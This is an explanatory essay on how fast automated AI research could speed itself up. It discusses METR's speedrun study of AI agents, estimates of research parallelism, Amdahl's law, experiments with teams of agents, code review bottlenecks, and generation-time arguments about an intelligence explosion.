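To estimate how much work human progress takes, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which took them 142 hours and improved speed by 9.8% in total. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, then scaled up the results because the estimates for the six known cases were too low. Both methods gave very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The whole contest took about 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000.

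METR then gave six AI models the version of the code from March 2026, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each model could use up to 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries many changes will find some that only appear to help. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was just noise. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Each gain was about as large as one or two human contributions.

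The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' changes were good enough to accept, but those changes accounted for only 50% to 60% of the gain in speed. He particularly liked one by GPT-5.5 that made the program about 0.4% faster by changing how it loads its training text. But he described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which combined a few settings in different ways.

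These results broadly match the apple-picking model. The weakest agents soon stopped improving, and the stronger ones gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, so each further gain cost more than the last. The dollar figures are much less certain. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR believes its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, but doubts a cheaper setup would have raised the maximum gain much. The starting code already contained some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy gains for the agents to find.

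METR's study covers agents working alone, and people working with AI may do better than either alone. AI models have also improved since the study. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Skill at exploring unfamiliar games may carry over to research, but METR did not test this.

The human results give mixed evidence for fishing-out. Before the 19th record, a 1% improvement cost about $200, less than a tenth of the later figure. Most of those early records used techniques that other researchers had already developed, so the true cost was higher, but contestants could still take these easy gains only once. After those early records, the cost of a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the idea production function, that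 means a β of about zero, or no fishing-out.

METR found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. The contributors it interviewed said good ideas were getting scarcer but their tools and intuitions were improving, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. The language model's estimates of effort also agreed only weakly with what contributors reported. The result is therefore weak evidence that β is zero for AI research in general, but it shows that returns need not diminish steadily at every stage of a project.

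### Speeding up only part of the work

Even if AI makes rapid progress on one part of an algorithm, the other parts can limit the total. Cunningham and colleagues show this with an algorithm that has two necessary steps, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, and 1/A is the total compute the steps use. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2. Each step then uses half a unit of compute, so the total is 1 and A is 1. If AI can improve only the second step, A changes as follows.

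| A₁ | A₂ | Total cost | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.505 | 1.98 |

The first doubling of A₂ raises A by a third. Once A₂ has increased tenfold, the second step accounts for only a tenth of the total cost, and another tenfold improvement raises A by 9%. A cannot exceed 2 unless the first step also improves.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. While the second step still uses a large share of the resources, better AI improves the algorithm, which makes AI better again, and progress can speed up. The acceleration fades once the first step uses most of the resources. A low ceiling on improvements to the second step also ends the spurt. If that step is a kernel already running at 50% efficiency, A₂ can only rise from 2 to 4, so the spurt ends at an A of 1.33.

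They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and to help less with designing new architectures. Their rough calibration suggests the overall feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

A growth spurt can therefore look like the start of an intelligence explosion and still end after a modest gain. But the limit lasts only as long as the first step stays difficult. Human researchers can keep improving that step, and a new AI model might learn to do so too. If AI begins to improve both steps, the formula gives no ceiling, because A doubles whenever both A₁ and A₂ double.

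### Flattening test scores and new methods

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) sees diminishing returns in AI scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. The best score rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but by only 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that each improvement is becoming more expensive and that AI shows no sign of improving itself.

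The scores can't support this conclusion, because no model can score above 100%. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. If the first scores 60%, the next three score 80%, 90% and 95%, so the gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5. Annual gains on any such test must eventually fall towards zero, whether progress in AI is slowing down, steady or speeding up.

Unlike MMLU scores, METR's time horizon has no maximum. It is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in January that this length was growing steadily and exponentially, and that the pace during 2025 had matched the earlier trend. By contrast, the gain on MMLU was smallest in 2025, according to El Louadi's figures. The time horizon still depends on having hard enough tasks, and METR added more of them to keep up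 with newer models.

El Louadi's point about rising spending is stronger. It fits the pattern Bloom and colleagues found in other fields, and steady growth in time horizons doesn't rule it out. But estimating r also requires the growth rate of A, and a test score approaching 100% can't be used to measure A.

Reasoning models show how a new method can make new gains possible. These models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct solutions. Besides the older work of training models to predict text, researchers could now improve things such as the choice of practice problems and the time a model spends thinking.

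El Louadi argues that reasoning models soon reached their own limits, with gains levelling off after two to four additional reasoning steps. This may be true of a particular model, but time horizons kept growing through 2025, so it did not stop progress overall. El Louadi also argues that people designed the reasoning method, which fits the apple-picking model, in which people make the discoveries that agents cannot reach.

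Some of the gain from reasoning models can nevertheless happen only once. If a developer starts by using 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth has to come from more total compute or better methods. Extrapolating from the years when the share was rising would therefore overstate later progress. A forecast from before 2024 based only on text prediction, however, would have missed the new method.

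## What is lost when many researchers work at once

Even if good ideas never became scarcer, doubling the number of researchers would probably not double the pace of progress, because of the duplication and coordination losses that λ measures. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast (10^0.6), and a hundred times as many make it about sixteen times as fast. The average researcher contributes about 40% as much as before in the first case and 16% in the second. By the same arithmetic, a field cut to a hundredth of its size would keep about a sixteenth of its pace, which matters for small or secret projects under a cap.

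These losses depend on how many people are working now, whereas fishing-out depends on what has already been discovered. If half the researchers leave, the rest immediately become more productive.

### Duplicated work

Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random to test. Ten researchers will test between nine and ten different ideas, so they duplicate almost no work. A hundred researchers will test about 63, and a thousand will test nearly all 100, about ten times each. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, which corresponds to a λ of 0.8. The second multiplies it by only 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of 0.2.

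In this example λ falls as the field becomes crowded, although the formula treats it as a constant. An estimate of λ from a field that grew by a few percent a year may therefore be too high for a sudden thousandfold increase.

Real researchers don't choose problems at random, because they read each other's papers and avoid ones that someone else has nearly solved. They can't do this when companies keep their methods secret. Repeating a test also has some value, because the second attempt may reveal a mistake in the first.

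### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim that became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and each one adds to the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a team of 10 has 45 and a team of 100 has 4,950. If each pair talks for fifteen minutes a week, each person spends a little over two hours talking in the smaller team and almost 25 hours in the larger one.

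Hierarchy removes most of these conversations. If the hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 495. Modular work reduces it further, because once engineers agree on how the parts of a program will connect, each team can change its own part without consulting the others. But information that passes through several leaders may arrive late or distorted, and an improvement that affects several parts at once still requires the teams to consult each other.

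Brooks was writing about projects close to a deadline. Over several years, newcomers do more work than it took to train them, so his law is better evidence about sudden expansions than about gradual growth.

### Large teams and large fields

In the best-known study of team size, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams develop existing ones. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reported that small teams drew more on older and less popular ideas.

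Wu and colleagues relied on a measure of disruption, D, that compares how later works cite a paper and the earlier works in its reference list:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. If 50 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the references, D is 0.3. D ranges from 1, for a paper that completely replaces its predecessors, to −1, for a paper that later works always cite together with them.

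John Walsh, who studies innovation, told The Conversation that small teams may take more chances because they put less money and fewer careers at risk. He noted that the effect already appears as teams grow from one person to ten. But *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that, for scientific papers, the advantage of small teams is largely an artefact of measurement. The formula for D can produce artefacts. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, n_j and n_k are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1.

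Even if the original finding is right, it is little help in estimating λ. It is about the kind of work that teams of different sizes produce, and a team that develops an existing idea may raise algorithmic efficiency more than one that starts a new line of research.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) addresses the question more directly by comparing whole fields. Chu and Evans used 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects to test what happens as a field publishes more papers per year. In their statistical fit, 49% of papers have a D above zero when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year. The share falls to 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000.

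As a field grows, its most-cited papers also become harder to displace. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. These results don't depend on D, so criticism of that measure doesn't apply to them.

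Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Overloaded readers judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones, which discourages unfamiliar ideas. New ideas also compete for attention, so none gets enough to spread through the whole field.

Their figures give a rough λ if papers stand for research effort and highly disruptive papers stand for progress. As fields grow from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of papers in the top 5% for disruption falls from 8.8% to 3.6% to 0.6%, so the number of these papers rises from 88 to 360 to 600. The first tenfold increase in all papers multiplies the highly disruptive ones by about four, for a λ of 0.6, and the second multiplies them by 1.7, for a λ of 0.2. Counting every paper with a D above zero as progress gives a λ of about 0.7 for both increases.

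This calculation could easily attribute the effects of fishing-out to crowding, because larger fields are often older. Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field may explore many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. They find that field size has an effect beyond that of the passage of time, but can't rule out other causes.

### Estimates of λ

Economists have estimated λ many times, with very different results. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only 2.5 times as fast. Estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research by labour, and lower when it includes only rich countries. AI research uses labour in rich countries, so it is unclear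 whether the average should be adjusted up or down.

Other economists assume a value, as Bloom and colleagues did. At 0.75, their lower value, a hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress 32 times as fast.

When a field grows steadily, economists can estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β. If effort grows at 20% a year and A at 10%, a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.6 fits as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 2. To tell these pairs apart, economists would need to see what happens when effort changes suddenly. The table shows what would happen if effort jumped tenfold and then continued to grow at 20% a year.

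| λ | β | Immediate rise in the growth rate of A | A after five years, compared with no jump | A in the long run, compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 times | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 2 | 10 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |

All three cases reach the same long-run gain, because it depends only on the ratio. A higher λ brings the gain sooner. Historical data from a steadily growing field are therefore least informative about the early effect of a sudden surge in research, and AI systems that could replace researchers would cause such a surge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people.

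Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set λ to 0.6 in their model of AI research, and say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for its value. They also separate research effort into labour and computing power for experiments:

research effort = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

They set α to 0.5. With compute fixed, the pace of progress then depends on the number of parallel researchers raised to the power λα, which is 0.3. They are uncertain about this exponent, so they use a range of 0.15 to 0.6.

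They apply this to a scenario in which a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3). Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). The effect of speed is larger because λ does not apply to it. A faster researcher can finish one experiment before choosing the next and has no additional colleagues to consult. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

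This result depends on the guess about λ. If λ were 0.2, the 30 copies would make progress 1.4 times as fast instead of 2.8 times, and the total would be about 8. If λ were 1, the total would be 30. Davidson and Houlden recognise that their best evidence is about the ratio of the growth of results to the growth of inputs, so they hold that ratio fixed when they vary λα. A higher λα therefore implies a higher β.

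### When the researchers are copies

Several causes of a low λ would be weaker for AI copies. Copies start with the same knowledge, so they avoid much of the training that, in Brooks's account, slows a project when new people join. Copies at the same company also have no careers to protect by hiding results from each other, although rival companies would still duplicate one another's work.

AI copies could also communicate better than people, who must put their thoughts into words. Davidson and Houlden suggest that copies could share their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. They guess that better coordination could make AI systems three to ten times as efficient. Today's agents still mostly communicate in text, which takes computing power to read. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of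 the number of agents, as does the number of pairs in a human team.

Copies of one model may also be more likely than people to duplicate work, because they share the same knowledge and habits, while people with different backgrounds have different hunches about what to try. Suppose the model finds only 20 of the 100 promising ideas in the earlier example attractive. A hundred copies choosing independently would test at most those 20, compared with about 63 for a hundred people choosing at random. A developer could avoid the duplication by giving each copy a different idea from a shared list, but someone or something would have to put the less obvious ideas on the list.

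*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of duplication. On its scale, where 0 means no overlap between agents, teams scored 0.41 to 0.50. Overlap was lowest when one agent assigned the work and highest when the agents discussed it as equals. But the paper defines the score once as the similarity of the agents' outputs and once as the share of subtasks that several agents performed, so the score is not a precise measure of wasted work.

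### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim and colleagues also ran the most thorough of these experiments on whether teams outperform single agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, comparing a single agent with four team designs. In one design, the agents worked independently and a program combined their answers. In the other three, a lead agent directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both approaches.

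Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. If dividing the work caused no loss, three agents with a third of the budget each should do as well as one agent with all of it. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did only 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best team design | Change with the worst team design |
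|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions divided easily into parts. One agent could study company filings while another read regulatory news and a third assessed business operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

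When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents usually made the results worse. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. If it extends to research, better models would gain less from teamwork on any given task, but they could also attempt harder tasks, where teams might help again.

The work of coordination grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns to complete a task, a team with a lead agent took 28, and a team that combined direction with debate took 44. Across the designs, the number of turns grew roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but it is based on teams of at most four. In separate tests with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best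 with seven, while a stronger one improved little beyond five when a lead agent directed the work.

Some of this overhead went into checking. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more. Duplicated work therefore reduced errors only when an agent compared the results.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to eight copies of the same model. The copies took turns discussing a question for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and then one of them gave a final answer. With one of the models tested, accuracy on abstract algebra questions was 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. These results come from a test in which the researchers padded the shorter discussions with filler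 text to the same length as the longer ones, to check that the longer ones were not just harder to read.

The fall from four copies to eight is weak evidence because it amounts to four answers out of 51, from 17 questions that the system answered three times each. Another model's larger drop, of 27 percentage points on logical reasoning between one copy and eight, supports the same pattern. The smallest models did worse as soon as they worked with other copies. But the study used models from 2024 and exam questions that one person could answer alone, so it is better evidence of how discussion can confuse a group than of how a group divides up research.

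Agents can also work in parallel without communicating, by making many attempts and keeping the best. In tests of ten leading agents, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that this brought no consistent gains, partly because of a "verification gap", in which the system produces a correct attempt but can't recognise it. Giving a single agent more time did not reliably help either. The verification gap should be smaller in research with an automatic test, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where a program can time every attempt. It should matter more for ideas that only a large and expensive training run can test.

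The best way to organise the work also varies between models. *WybeCoder* (2026) compared a single agent working step by step with a system that divides programming tasks among several agents. The divided system did much better than the single agent with Gemini 3, but worse with GPT-5 and two Claude models. On some larger sorting programs, it kept improving the code over hundreds of model calls, though the evidence is anecdotal.

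These experiments measure success on fixed tasks, usually with fewer than ten agents. For AI research, λ concerns the pace of discovery among perhaps thousands of agents over months, so the experiments give no reason to prefer a λ of 0.6 to one of 0.2 or 1. But they show that the loss depends heavily on whether the work can be divided, and adding agents cannot remove the wait when one step needs the result of another.

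## Steps in research that cannot be done in parallel

A company can get more research labour by adding researchers or by making its researchers faster. When each step depends on the one before, only faster researchers shorten the work. Neither change shortens the time spent waiting for something else, such as a training run.

Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, with 40 spent on work that colleagues could share, 40 on a chain of decisions, and 20 waiting for experiments. If sharing the work causes no losses (a λ of 1), the project takes the following number of days.

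| Change | Shared work | Chain of decisions | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten times as many researchers | 4 | 40 | 20 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Researchers ten times as fast | 4 | 4 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Both | 0.4 | 4 | 20 | 24.4 | 4.1 |
| Both, with experiments half as long | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 14.4 | 6.9 |

Once the researchers are fast, increasing their number tenfold saves less than four days, while halving the wait for experiments saves ten days.

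### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The usual formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If p is 90% and s is 100, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. A ten-month project would then take one month for the part that doesn't get faster and about three days for the rest. With p at 90%, the speed-up never exceeds 10, however large s becomes.

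Raising s from 100 to 1,000 only increases the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9, while keeping s at 100 and raising p from 90% to 99% increases it to about 50. So once AI researchers are fast, the share of the work that stays slow matters more than making them even faster. That share can change as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli describes a case where the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, so those tasks eventually limit overall progress.

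Amdahl's law also assumes that the job consists of the same steps before and after the speedup. Researchers who think 100 times as fast might plan each experiment much more carefully and run fewer of them, in which case a limit calculated from how researchers spend their time today would not apply.

### Which steps better software could shorten

Training runs are probably the longest wait in AI research. They can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A training run adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so a developer can't do them all at once. If better software doubles algorithmic efficiency, a developer can train an equally capable model in about half the time, but it then gives up the stronger model it could have trained in the original time.

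Experiments often depend on earlier results too. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that abundant AI labour could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early and make better use of small ones. Some expected only a small effect. The researchers' guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's and were highly uncertain. Scarce computing power can also delay experiments that don't depend on one another.

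Evaluation can get faster as models do. If a test consists of long programming tasks, a faster model finishes it sooner, and copies can work on separate tasks at the same time. Neither helps when the test depends on events in the outside world. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) gives the example of a system that needs lengthy training in the physical world, where trials can't be sped up. Most AI research happens on computers, so this limit affects it less than biology or robotics.

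Work also has to wait while people review results and decide what to do next. Software can summarize the results, but it can't make people read or think much faster. To remove this wait, a company has to either let AI make more of the decisions or drop some of the checks.

### What happened when AI sped up programming

At software companies, AI has already sped up one step of the work while people continued to do the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

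The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's output by 46%. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18% from adopting AI, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows as developers use the tools more.

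Reviewers could not keep up, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company coped mainly by moving review to AI tools, which reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but the reversal rate misses many defects.

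The company was willing to let people do less review, so human review did not hold output at its old level. An AI developer could also stop waiting for human review in its research, but its staff would then know less about what its systems had changed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

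| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and this human work. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value of zero means that neither can replace the other at all.

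Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so the bottleneck in these data is tighter. If both inputs start with equal weight, unlimited AI output would double the total under Amdahl's law, but would raise it by only 26% with an elasticity of 0.25.

Neither study measures research progress. A pull request that corrects a spelling mistake counts as much as one that halves the cost of training a model. A developer may also finish a product but not release it because few people want it. Most of these developers were not waiting for large training runs, so the results tell us little about how much training would delay AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster its research became.

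### More researchers or faster ones

The idea production function implies that a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He argues that engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many join, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

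Trammell proposes that the available tools set a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at any one time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, it has no effect. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, AI progress can still accelerate without limit, but this takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

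Hardly anyone has studied which of these cases applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and the same fixed period to work on it, to find out when additional agents stop helping.

A limit on the number of researchers would matter less if they were also very fast. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland argue that speed is valuable by imagining three companies with the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year.

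| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company's staff | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to achieve so little in its week that NormalCorp could match it in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that AutomatedCorp has at least as large an advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, so it should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why slowing researchers down would affect progress so much more than speeding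 them up.

A reader who replied to the post offered the possible explanation that AI companies have adapted their methods to the number of people and chips they have. A company that suddenly had SlowCorp's resources would struggle, but one that had always worked under those limits might have learned to finish its largest training runs in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much, so the comparison gives no clear estimate for AutomatedCorp.

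Another reply is that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage would come from speed, since at a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would help only about as much as a fivefold increase in speed.

The thought experiment deliberately leaves out delays that faster thinking can't remove. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the possibility that AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on one training run, because the company it represents has only one calendar year. However fast its researchers think, that company can complete only about four three-month training runs in sequence that year.

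### Generation time and runaway growth

Generation time is the time from an improvement in AI to its use in making the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that generation time determines whether AI progress could follow a curve with a vertical asymptote, where capability would pass every finite level before a certain date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but the curve might describe part of the process well.

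Many models of AI improving itself start from the idea production function and replace human researchers with AI systems. If research effort is a fixed amount of compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, the formula becomes:

dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

A has a vertical asymptote if its exponent is above 1. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is a different quantity from the returns parameter. The two are related as follows:

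Ord's exponent = 1 + λ − β = 1 + β(r − 1), where r = λ/β

If β is positive, Ord's exponent is above 1 exactly when the returns parameter is. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns parameter is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

Ord objects that this formula assumes every tiny improvement in AI immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a developer has to turn an improvement into a working system before that system can contribute to the search, so progress comes in steps.

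Suppose each generation takes three months and brings a larger gain than the one before. The first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. A is about 1,000 times its starting value after one year and about 70 billion times after two. This is faster than exponential growth, but it has no vertical asymptote, because only a limited number of generations fit before any given date and each multiplies A by a finite factor. This holds however large the gains become, as long as generation time is fixed.

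An asymptote is possible only if generation time approaches zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. A would then pass every finite level in that time, even if each generation added only the same fixed amount. But if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote.

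Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent might redesign the software around it in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades.

He considers it plausible that each generation would multiply A by a roughly constant factor. Progress would then accelerate as long as automation kept making generations shorter, and would become steady exponential growth once they could get no shorter. It would eventually level off as A approached some other limit, such as the best possible design for a given kind of hardware.

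The steady phase could still be extremely fast. If each generation raises A by 20%, then in a year A doubles if a new generation arrives every three months, grows ninefold if one arrives every month, and grows about 13,000-fold if one arrives every week. Ord warns that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

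### Retraining from scratch

Shorter training runs could reduce the time between model generations, but they would use up some of developers' efficiency gains. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow an acceleration. It starts by assuming that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles.

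To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the time it takes to train a model. They can do this with one more doubling of efficiency, provided they use it to train an equally capable model faster rather than a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally greater when acceleration would otherwise be very fast, since developers who would have needed one doubling now need two.

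Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model of a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all AI research before developers have time to shorten their training runs. The table shows how many months pass in the model before AI capability becomes infinite. Each row assumes a different number of software doublings before the pace of progress doubles, and the last row also assumes a faster initial pace.

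| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the acceleration last about twice as long if the first training run takes 30 days and about three times as long if it takes 100. The delay is much larger than 20% because training starts out slow compared with the rest of the research. If automation arrives gradually, developers can shorten training as they go, so the 20% estimate is more appropriate.

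Both calculations allow training time to keep shrinking. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide the work among enough chips. If training has a minimum length, Ord's argument also rules out the infinite capability that the spreadsheet model ends with. The model's figures are therefore better evidence about the size of the delay than about where progress would end.

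Developers can improve an existing model with further training, better instructions or better tools instead of training a new one from scratch. Forethought suggests that such improvements could allow a very fast acceleration without retraining, but it did not model them. Ord expects the quickest of these methods to stop producing gains soon, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much any of them can achieve. Ord suggests governments might require companies to disclose how long each generation of models takes them, which could help settle the question.

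### A limit on speed

Serial steps limit how fast AI can improve, but not how capable it can eventually become. If each generation raises capability by 30%, capability rises tenfold in nine generations. Nine generations take a little over two years if each takes three months, and nine weeks if each takes one week. Progress stops at a particular level only if there is some other cause, such as a ceiling on capability or a decision to end the research.

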